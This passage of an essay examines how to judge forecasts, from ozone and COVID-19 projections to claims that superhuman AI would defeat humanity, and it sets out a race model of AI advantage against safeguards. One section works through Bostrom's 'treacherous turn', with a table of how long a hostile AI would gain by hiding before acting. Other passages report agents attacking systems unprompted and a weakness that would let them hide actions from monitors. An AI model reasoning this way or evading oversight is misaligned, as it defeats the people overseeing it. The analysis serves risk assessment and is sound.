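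The 2065 figure depends heavily on assuming that production would have kept growing for decades. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, so governments would probably have taken some action without it. The 2013 estimate is more reliable because it covers a much shorter period. Doubts about the growth rate don't weaken the basic warning, because chlorine in the atmosphere rose while companies were making more CFCs and began to fall in the 1990s after they cut production.

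Molina and Rowland were right about the outcome but missed an important part of the mechanism. They expected ozone to thin gradually high in the stratosphere. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and others then found that reactions on icy clouds were destroying ozone lower down, much faster than the models had predicted.

### The Imperial College projections

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about it. They said a complete lack of response was unlikely. A week later, the British government ordered people to stay at home.

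Over the next two years, about 165,000 people in the United Kingdom died within 28 days of a positive COVID-19 test, and nearly a million died of the disease in the United States. Both totals are far below the projections, as critics point out, but they don't show that the projections were wrong, because people did respond. The American total was almost half the projection despite restrictions and, from the end of 2020, vaccines.

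Sweden offers a partial test because it never ordered a general lockdown. Researchers who applied a similar model there projected about 96,000 deaths by July 2020 without any control measures, and about 5,500 people died. However, the government banned large gatherings and moved older pupils to online lessons, and many people chose to stay at home. We therefore can't learn much from Sweden about a country where nobody responds, but it shows that a country could avoid most of the projected deaths in that first wave without a lockdown.

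Estimates of how many lives the lockdowns saved differ enormously, mainly because researchers compare them with different things:

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues (2020) | Government measures in 11 European countries, against no change in behaviour | About 3.1 million deaths avoided by early May 2020 |
| Knock and colleagues (2021) | Lockdown in England one week earlier | About 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave |
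| Herby and colleagues (2022) | Average lockdown in spring 2020, against much weaker rules | About 3% fewer deaths |

Flaxman and Knock both worked with the Imperial group, so their studies are not independent checks on its projections. Flaxman's figure for the effect of government measures also includes the effect of any care that people would have taken anyway. In the United States, Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to shops and other businesses fell by 60%, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Herby and colleagues left out studies based on epidemic models, and their critics object to how they chose and weighted the rest.

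So the response as a whole probably saved a great many lives, but it is much less certain how much compulsion added. The projections were also only one reason people responded. Many had already seen reports of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy.

### Two prevention paradoxes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the German virologist Christian Drosten complained of a "prevention paradox": because Germany had avoided the worst, people thought the government had overreacted. This is now the popular meaning of the term. Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, so the warning that prompted it looks false.

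The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had introduced the term in 1981 for a different observation, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person who takes part. He estimated that if men changed their diet enough to lower their cholesterol by 10%, about one in 50 would avoid a heart attack by age 55. The other 49 might eat differently for decades and gain nothing. Among a million men, that would still prevent 20,000 heart attacks.

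Rose's paradox is about how a benefit is spread across people, and it holds even if everyone agrees on the size of the benefit, while the popular version is about whether there was any benefit at all. The two can occur together, since someone who sees no benefit in their own life may also doubt that the original danger was real.

### "It didn't happen because we warned you"

Forecasters whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can use the popular paradox as a convenient excuse and claim that their warning prevented it. If people took even small precautions, the claim is hard to disprove. It is also sometimes true, as it largely is for ozone, so we can't simply reject it.

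Suppose we initially give a warning a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the disaster has an 80% chance of happening without precautions and a 20% chance with them. If it is unsound, the chance is 5% either way. If the disaster doesn't happen, the chance that the warning was sound falls to 46% if people took precautions and to 17% if they took none.

When people have acted on a warning and the event doesn't happen, that is therefore only weak evidence against the forecaster. It isn't evidence in the forecaster's favour either, because the event is at least as likely not to happen if the warning was unsound. Someone who says "it didn't happen because we warned you" needs other evidence, such as the measured fall in chlorine. The calculation also shows why outcomes in places that took no precautions are so informative.

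Forecasters can make it harder to abuse the excuse that a warning prevented the event by stating what they expect to happen if nothing is done. They should say which actions would count as doing something, how much each should reduce the danger, and by when the danger should appear without them. They should also say in advance what would count against their forecasts. For example, someone warning about the year-2000 bug could have written in 1998 that businesses that made no repairs would suffer serious failures at least ten times as often as those that did. A survey could have tested that claim by the end of January 2000.

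This doesn't work if everyone takes precautions, or if the event can happen only once and would affect the whole world. Forecasters then have to rely on earlier signs, as the ozone researchers did when they measured chlorine. If they can't name one, they are asking people to trust an argument that no observation could correct.

### Can anyone respond?

Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict. Harel (2026) likewise concludes in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that predictions change outcomes only where agents are involved. But people can also intervene in natural processes. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. If astronomers now forecast that a small asteroid would hit the Earth in thirty years, the forecast might well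 be self-defeating, because it could lead people to deflect the asteroid.

An outcome forecast is weaker when its audience can change the result. Suppose a disaster has a 90% chance of happening if nobody acts. If there is a 50% chance that people will act on the warning, and an 80% chance that their action will prevent the disaster, the overall chance falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 54%. A forecaster who says 90% without stating the condition is in effect assuming that nobody will act on the warning. That is an odd assumption for anyone who publishes a warning, including people who warn about AI in the hope that companies will pause.

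The forecaster also has to consider whether people's response will make the event more likely. In Merton's example, two countries that both believe war is inevitable arm themselves against each other, and their preparations help cause the war. People may also respond too little, even when they can do more. Climate scientists have been warning governments for decades, yet long-term warming is still about to pass 1.5 °C.

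## Do claims of an eventual AI advantage resemble the forecasts that held?

Yudkowsky and Soares warn about superhuman AI in the hope that people won't build it, but they present their forecast as unusually safe. Their 2025 book explains easy and hard calls with everyday examples. Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery will draw or trace every molecule of an ice cube in hot water, but it's an easy call that your ticket will lose and the ice will melt. They consider the date of superhuman AI and the method it would use against humanity hard calls, but Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes them as describing its ability to win as "a very easy call".

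The lottery and ice cube forecasts have far more evidence behind them than the claim about AI. Anyone can calculate the odds of a lottery ticket, and people have watched countless ice cubes melt, but nobody has seen a superhuman AI fight humanity. Quirk searched the book for "easy call" and lists twelve examples. Six are about superhuman AI, so nobody can check them yet. Others are about events whose outcome the authors already knew, such as a call, set in 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. In another example, it would have been an easy call in 1972 that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her airliner broke up at about 10,000 metres, but she survived.

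### Three claims in one warning

The warning combines three claims: that someone will build an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task, that it would have the means to defeat humanity, and that it would use them. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's claim that this technology "will predictably be developed at some point", which is an open-ended forecast. The other two claims are conditional on someone building it, as is the book's title, which could be true even if nobody ever does. The full thesis is narrower still, because it covers only AI built with something like current techniques and understanding.

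The third claim doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own goals, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Reviewers often accept one of these claims and doubt another. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and could defeat us, but is less persuaded that they would choose to. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* also accepts that a superintelligence could win, but leaves open whether developers could give an AI safe goals and guesses that current projects will fall short of a general superintelligence. Kraus considers it unsettled whether an AI could defeat us and whether it would choose to. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes both claims.

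Confidence in the whole forecast requires near certainty about every part. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the institute where the book's authors work puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99%. To reach even 95%, each of the three claims needs about a 98% chance, given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives the first two claims 90% each and the third 50% would get about 40% for the whole forecast.

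Alexander's own figure is below 25%, but he argues that a sceptic who multiplies many uncertain steps will find it hard to get below a 5 to 10% chance of the full disaster within ten years. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, replied that the review makes mistakes but gets the most important part right.

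The earlier cases suggest six things to look for in an outcome forecast. For each, the table gives one forecast that had it and one that lacked it.

| What to look for | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| A measured trend in a known direction | Warming will pass 1.5 °C | People will hibernate |
| Several routes with no shared weakness | The Allies will defeat Japan | Fusion power will become profitable |
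| No opponent who can adapt | Halley's comet will return | A strong army will beat guerrillas |
| A clearly defined event | A country will test a nuclear bomb | Russia will win in Ukraine |
| A deadline or another way to fail | Fusion electricity by 1975 | A flying car is coming |
| A fairly chosen reference class | Shares that double often crash | Inventions that people doubt arrive in the end |

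### A trend in ability but not in power

The claim that someone will build superhuman AI does well on the first test, because METR's measurements show AI abilities rising fast and the rise has known causes. Kraus reports the book's reasons for expecting the rise to continue: some companies openly plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics prevents machines from having better minds than living things.

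The claim also requires less than most technology forecasts because it doesn't depend on wide use. Concorde and the Aerocar both flew, but disappointed their supporters because few people went on using them. If a single AI could defeat everyone, one working example would be enough, even if it were too expensive for ordinary use. The forecast looks strong, though it could still fail if progress levels off or governments agree to stop.

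Nobody has measured a similar trend in the power of AI relative to humanity. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this a central argument of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people are powerful mainly because of their tools, which include AI. The relevant contest would then be between a new AI and people equipped with slightly older ones, and the new AI would gain on them only if it improved faster than their defences did.

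Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about this gap in terms of training compute. One thought enough well-behaved AIs could stop a hostile one trained with ten times as much compute. Another replied that a tenfold difference might be larger than the difference between monkeys and humans, and that the defending AIs would belong to rival companies and countries. Neither had data, so nobody can say yet whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

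Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction is useful because researchers can test it long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In a reply the same year, Alexander and the AI Futures Project objected that people were already using chatbots for medical and legal work, without waiting for institutions to adopt them. The two sides later agreed in a joint essay that AI should not control critical systems and that alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, is unsolved.

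### Many routes and a few shared conditions

An AI that wanted to defeat humanity would need only one plan to work. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes how an AI might win quickly through new technology or better strategy, or how AI systems might gradually gather resources until they controlled the future. The Argument compares human plans to contain a superintelligence with five-year-olds plotting a cookie raid. The children can't guard against clues they don't know adults will notice.

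However, these routes are not independent. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus suggests defences for several stages, such as better security at AI companies and biological laboratories. Better laboratory security would stop only some plans, but he also suggests having cheap language models read an AI's memory and messages for signs of plotting, which could stop nearly all of them.

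According to The Argument, people probably wouldn't follow even a perfect containment plan, since many already run AI-written code without supervision. That is a good reason not to rely on monitoring. But it also means that the AI's many routes depend partly on one condition, human carelessness, and people could become more careful.

Several routes also depend on how fast an AI could do science. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to learn a great deal from existing data and simulations, then use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research enormously, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily build self-copying factories. The argument from many routes is therefore convincing for an AI far beyond any human but much weaker for one only slightly ahead.

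### An opponent that can prepare

The authors compare a fight against superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. A person can adapt to each of its moves and still lose. But in chess, both sides start with equal pieces and follow fixed rules, while people can decide what an AI may use, monitor it, or refuse to build it. The comparison fits best once the AI has escaped all control.

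Reason argues that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for any mind to steer, however intelligent. But an AI could still gain an advantage without predicting everything if it coped with uncertainty better than its opponents, as a winning general does. Reason also argues that language models only predict, while hand-written software does the planning in AI agents. That is out of date, since companies now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks.

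How well people can adapt depends on how suddenly the danger appears. In the book's story, the AI Sable gets much smarter when its developers run it on far more chips at once. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects that this invented technique creates the sudden jump the book's argument depends on, when the book should argue that such a jump is likely. If AI improves gradually, people will see weaker systems misbehave first.

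Kraus also finds it implausible that people in the story take so little notice of Sable. It can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. A rough real-world comparison is the proof that Claude reportedly helped to find in November 2026. METR had assessed Claude's developer by then, although the company redacted much of the evidence. People have been more watchful in reality than in the story, but this doesn't show that they are watchful enough.

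Buck Shlegeris, who researches AI safety at Redwood Research, shares the worry but is less certain. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, recommends the book and has some sympathy for its claim that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he thinks the book often moves from there to the claim that everyone will die whenever someone builds one. That follows only if the world hardly changes first or the changes make no difference. Shlegeris expects powerful but weaker AIs to arrive earlier, giving researchers practice with misbehaving systems and many chances to reduce the risk.

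A commenter on his review compared this hope to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, but considered it only "moderately crazy". A similar exchange took place under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger had written that present safety work is insufficient but not irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill, who gives 1–40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, asked how anyone could be so sure it would be insufficient, and another commenter asked how anyone could be sure it would be enough.

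The question is fair and supports caution, but if nobody knows whether the safety work will succeed, the probability of disaster should be well above zero and also well below 95%. Quirk points out that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die".

### What would count against the claim?

"Everyone dies" is a clear event, although nobody would be left to score the forecast. "AI gains the upper hand" is much vaguer. Shlegeris thinks people might hand control to AIs weaker than the ones in the book, and a grader would have to decide whether that counts as defeat. The forecast's condition is vague too. If people survive a superhuman AI, a defender of the book could say that it wasn't a true superintelligence or that its makers had used better techniques. The book would need to rule out those excuses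 in advance.

The claim about motives is also disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having children but also left them with a taste for ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it with strange goals that appear only when it has new options. Kraus replies that AI companies can pause training to test the results and change course, which no engineer could do with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone may reveal little about one that is strong enough. Kraus sees no reason to expect such a sharp difference between the two.

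According to The Argument, the book treats the misbehaviour of existing AIs as a series of warning signs. If bad behaviour today is evidence that disaster is more likely, then good behaviour must be at least slight evidence that it is less likely. Good behaviour may be the weaker evidence, because a scheming AI would also behave well during tests.

Internet of Bugs goes further in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* and says that no evidence could change these forecasts. This claim is too strong, since a long halt in AI progress would count against the forecast that superhuman AI is coming. The complaint is fairer for the claims about means and motive, for which the forecasters offer few tests that anyone could run beforehand.

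### Do earlier false alarms matter?

Alexander defends open-ended warnings in the post *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In its main example, as SSC Podcast gives it, a doctor warns a patient that a new drug may be unsafe. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but the patient survives 250 mg and then 500 mg, decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when something will happen eventually, saying it might happen now "doesn't count as a failed prediction" if it doesn't.

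One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor should admit being wrong. The answer depends on what the doctor believed at the start. Suppose there are ten increasing doses, and the doctor initially believed there was a 10% chance that all were safe and a 9% chance for each dose that it would be the first deadly one.

| Doses survived | Chance that a later dose is deadly | Chance that the next one is |
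|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |
| 6 | 78% | 20% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Both sides are partly right. The doctor should lose confidence in the prediction with each safe dose, as forecasters should with each year that a technology fails to arrive. But each safe dose also makes the next one more dangerous, because fewer doses remain on which the harm could appear. Treating three false alarms as proof of safety is a serious mistake.

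The result changes if the doctor can keep adding doses to the list. With a hundred possible doses instead of ten, surviving nine lowers the overall danger only from 90% to 89%. But the tenth dose then has only about a 1% chance of being deadly, so the doctor can't also call it an emergency. People who warn that AI will become dangerous at some unknown higher level of ability face the same choice.

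The readers also discussed Fidel Castro, whose death people repeatedly predicted wrongly. Those mistakes were no reason to think him immortal at 90, because life tables show how long people live, but if he had reached 150 it would have been time to reconsider. AI has no equivalent of a life table, but one reader suggested that a forecaster could in principle still state a probability for each level of time, computing power or training data, and update it. A forecaster who instead says that every safe year is what the warning predicts can't count the lack of a refutation as evidence for the warning.

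Another reader asked which prediction of AI danger had failed, and had only seen links to claims still consistent with events. Yudkowsky has made at least one failed forecast about a different technology. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) reports that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* warns against relying too much on his near-certainty about AI. The failed nanotechnology forecast is a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't refute his arguments, since, as Shariatmadari says, a serial doom-monger can still be right.

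### Szilard, the Wrights and the failed apocalypses

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a long series of warnings that industrial technology would destroy civilization, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. If this is the right reference class, the base rate of disaster is zero. But people can only observe extinction forecasts failing, because no one would be left to record one that came true. Forecasts of smaller disasters are a fairer comparison, since people survive to record the ones that come true.

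Alexander discusses two speculative risks in Astral Codex Ten, only one of which materialized. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilize millions of people by force, but the predicted disaster never came. In early 2020, while COVID-19 was still spreading in China, commentators dismissed its danger as speculative. Alexander has no simple rule for telling such cases apart, but he thinks AI deserves more concern than most speculative risks.

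Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the reference class of meetings between societies with very different technology, such as the Aztecs facing Spanish guns. The Spanish had tens of thousands of local allies when they took the Aztec capital in 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. An AI might find human allies too, but the example doesn't show that better technology is enough by itself. Neither class fits AI closely enough to give a reliable base rate, so a probability of 95% or more has to rest almost entirely on the argument.

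If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cites Szilard and the Wright brothers as precedents on its website. Both examples are subject to survivorship bias because they were chosen after the technologies had arrived. They also support only the claim that someone will build superhuman AI, not that it could defeat us or would try to.

Szilard was also less certain than the comparison suggests. When he drafted the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, scientists had already split uranium, and Szilard had helped show that this released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Although he had a specific mechanism and laboratory evidence for it, the letter called extremely powerful bombs conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction, and said they might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

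In 1950 Szilard also warned that hydrogen bombs encased in material such as cobalt could produce enough radioactive fallout to kill everyone on Earth. Physicists took the idea seriously. Several governments have since had the knowledge and materials to attempt such a weapon, but nobody is known to have built one.

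## Is an eventual advantage enough when timing decides the contest?

Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI would eventually gain the means to defeat humanity. People might also eventually learn to control such systems, or agree on a halt that every country keeps. Even if both forecasts are correct, we can't tell from them who would win. If the first side to succeed settles the contest for good, the outcome depends only on which side gets there first.

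### Two certainties and one winner

Let x be the hazard rate at which AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to prevail over all opposition combined. Let y be the hazard rate at which people put effective safeguards or a binding halt in place. Suppose that both rates are constant and that neither event affects the other until one of them happens. In any short period, the chance that one of the two happens is proportional to x + y, and AI's share of that is x. So:

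P(AI first) = x / (x + y)

If AI would gain its advantage after 10 years on average and safeguards would arrive after 5, then the rates x and y are 0.1 and 0.2 a year. AI's advantage comes first with probability 0.1/0.3, or one in three, even though each event would eventually happen with probability 1 if the other didn't prevent it.

AI does this well, even though it takes twice as long on average, because constant hazard rates make both waits very uncertain. If each wait always fell within two years of its average, the safeguards would come first every time.

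Slowing AI down helps if nothing else changes. If the average wait for AI is 20 years instead of 10, AI comes first only 20% of the time. But safety researchers need capable systems to study, and they use AI in their work, so slower AI progress may also slow the safeguards. If both rates halve, AI still comes first one time in three. The table shows a middle case, in which half of y depends on AI progress and half depends on things like legislation, whose pace is independent of it.

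| Speed of AI progress | x | y | AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Double | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |

When two events depend on the same progress, their order can also be easier to forecast than either date. If one road runs 10 metres above a rising lake and another runs 15 metres above it, the lower one will flood first, even if nobody knows when either will flood. Similarly, suppose researchers can build reliable controls with help from AIs much weaker than the ones that could defeat us. The controls can then come first even if progress is fast, as long as researchers have enough time to build them before the stronger AIs arrive. If building the controls requires help from an AI that is already strong enough to defeat us, they will come too late however slow progress is. Shlegeris's hope that weaker AIs will give researchers practice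 is partly a forecast about this order.

Many safeguards would only delay the danger. Suppose the safeguards halve x when they arrive, instead of ending the contest. AI then gains its advantage with probability 1 again, but after about 17 years on average instead of 10. The extra years matter only if people use them to find a lasting solution. If people have a 5% chance of finding one each year after the safeguards arrive, AI still gains its advantage about 67% of the time. With a 20% chance each year, that falls to 47%.

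### Four years with the only bomb

Crossing a threshold first can leave a contest unsettled, although the formula doesn't allow for this. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one for the next four years, but its contest with the Soviet Union continued.

Americans generally expected the Soviets to build a bomb at some point. American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* says that when they did, "the worrisome part was the timing". Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents, trace what American intelligence had forecast:

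| Date of estimate | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, so the last estimate came three weeks after the test. An American aircraft had already picked up radioactive debris, but the analysts who wrote the estimate worked separately from the people studying the debris.

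The July 1948 forecast had a five-year horizon and dated the bomb nearly four years too late. For that horizon, Mullins's rule would have allowed an error of 18 months. Steury remarks that the estimates became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysts refined them.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the agency's forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb was off by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, but the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which he had sent to President Truman, called a bomb by that date only "remotely possible". The committee's chairman then read out the estimate of mid-1953.

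Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little usable uranium. But a source at a German chemical plant reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of it a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments could have supported far more uranium production than the surveys suggested was possible, but they trusted the surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

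They also based their estimate of Soviet progress on how long the American project had taken. But the Soviets knew that a bomb could work, had captured German scientists, and had spies inside the American project. According to Burr, the spies saved them a year or two. A follower can often move faster than the leader did, so the time the leader took is a poor guide to how long its lead will last.

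The atomic monopoly gave the United States the confidence to disband most of its wartime army and, in 1949, to promise to defend western Europe. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers assessed an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). They expected the attack to do enormous damage to Soviet industry, but not to force a surrender by itself.

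Some people did want to exploit the lead. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Truman's government offered a plan for such control in 1946, without an ultimatum, and the Soviets refused. The monopoly never became a decisive strategic advantage, though it might have with a faster build-up of bombs and a more ruthless government.

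Losing the American nuclear monopoly still had large effects. Burr says that the Soviet test helped persuade American officials to propose a huge increase in military spending and made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

The first superhuman AI might, like the first atomic bomb, give its owner or itself a lead too small or too short to win with, so we should be careful about treating its arrival as the end of the contest. But the comparison may be too reassuring. American leaders held back partly for moral and political reasons that an AI might not share, and an AI might copy itself much faster than the United States could build bombs.

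### Would a hostile AI wait?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI with goals of its own could gain an advantage by choosing when to act on them. While it was weak, it would behave well, because its developers would shut it down or retrain it if it didn't. It would act only when it was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". People would have to keep their safeguards working all the time, because the AI could wait for a single failure.

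The AI might also cross the threshold without anyone noticing. The Soviet test left debris in the air, but an AI hiding its abilities would try to leave no such trace.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers might discover its plans or replace it with a newer system, or a rival AI might get ahead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so an AI might not stay among the strongest for long.

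Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success if it acts now, and each year it waits adds 10 percentage points. Each year there is also some chance that people remove it before it acts. The table shows how long it should wait if it cares only about succeeding.

| Chance of removal per year | Best wait | Removed before acting | Acts and fails | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 34% | 0% | 66% |
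| 15% | 4 years | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| 40% | None | 0% | 80% | 20% |

If people rarely catch or replace such systems, the AI does better by waiting, and nobody sees a failed attempt. Better monitoring and faster replacement lower its chance of success and push it to act earlier, when it will probably fail where people can see it.

The table applies to an AI that knows its own odds. A real system might overestimate them and act too early, as governments have in many wars. The table also counts replacement as a loss for the AI. If newer models had similar goals, or if older ones could influence their training, the AI would lose much less by being replaced.

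The chance of detection may also be lower than developers think. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

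### Would people heed a warning?

A failed attempt by a weak AI would help people only if they responded before a stronger one tried. Optimists expect many small failures from which developers and governments learn what to fix. Pessimists reply that a failure is a useful warning only if it comes early enough, people blame AI for it, and they conclude that they want less AI. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for example, companies might buy more AI to defend themselves. If incidents get worse gradually, people may get used to them.

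Events in 2026 provide some evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems without being asked to, but caused little damage. In August, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a month later.

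Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in July could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

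Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because systems then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. His claim, applied to the race, is that extra time is most useful once AIs are strong enough to be worth studying but not yet strong enough to win. This is plausible, and it implies that the value of a pause depends on when it happens.

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model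 to help improve future ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

These delays are short compared with a year or two. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that once AI was improving itself, reaching the dangerous level would take six more generations of models. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the voluntary 14-day wait would add 12 weeks in total, which is less than Amodei said he wanted. The proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to what he wanted and might be enough.

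Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. "You need to stop the car!" he writes. This is a good objection if the driver learns nothing on the way. But if slower AI development gives researchers time to find out where the danger is, it could prevent a disaster rather than just delay it.

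*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

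Competition limits how long one company can wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that a company that stops alone can't tell whether its rivals have stopped too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies had already warned that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately, and asked the American government to support work on those tools.

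OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did not say where the limits should be, who would check them, or what would happen to a company that broke them. Other critics distrust the motives behind such proposals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would protect large companies from new competitors.

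OpenAI and Anthropic responded within months, and sometimes within weeks, to incidents that did little damage. But their pauses lasted only weeks, Google kept releasing models, and nearly five months after the July incident a legal speed limit was still a proposal. These events are too few to estimate y reliably. They suggest that a voluntary pause comes much sooner than a binding one, and the race formula depends on when the binding one comes.

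### Which decisions need a date?

American officials made one good decision about the Soviet bomb without knowing when it would come. In September 1947, General Eisenhower gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests. A temporary network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test. If its builders had relied on the estimate that the bomb would come in mid-1953 and taken their time, they might have missed the test.

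AI companies can likewise improve their security, let in independent evaluators and report incidents without knowing when superhuman AI will arrive. Rules can also depend on what a system can do rather than on a date. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that Amodei favours, at which a model that reaches a given level of ability would need evidence of its safety before its developer could go further. But such rules require tests that can still measure the strongest models, and METR has already had trouble measuring them.

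Other decisions need at least a rough date. A government that can sustain only a six-month pause has to choose when to start it. A university that trains safety researchers for five years needs some reason to think they will graduate in time.

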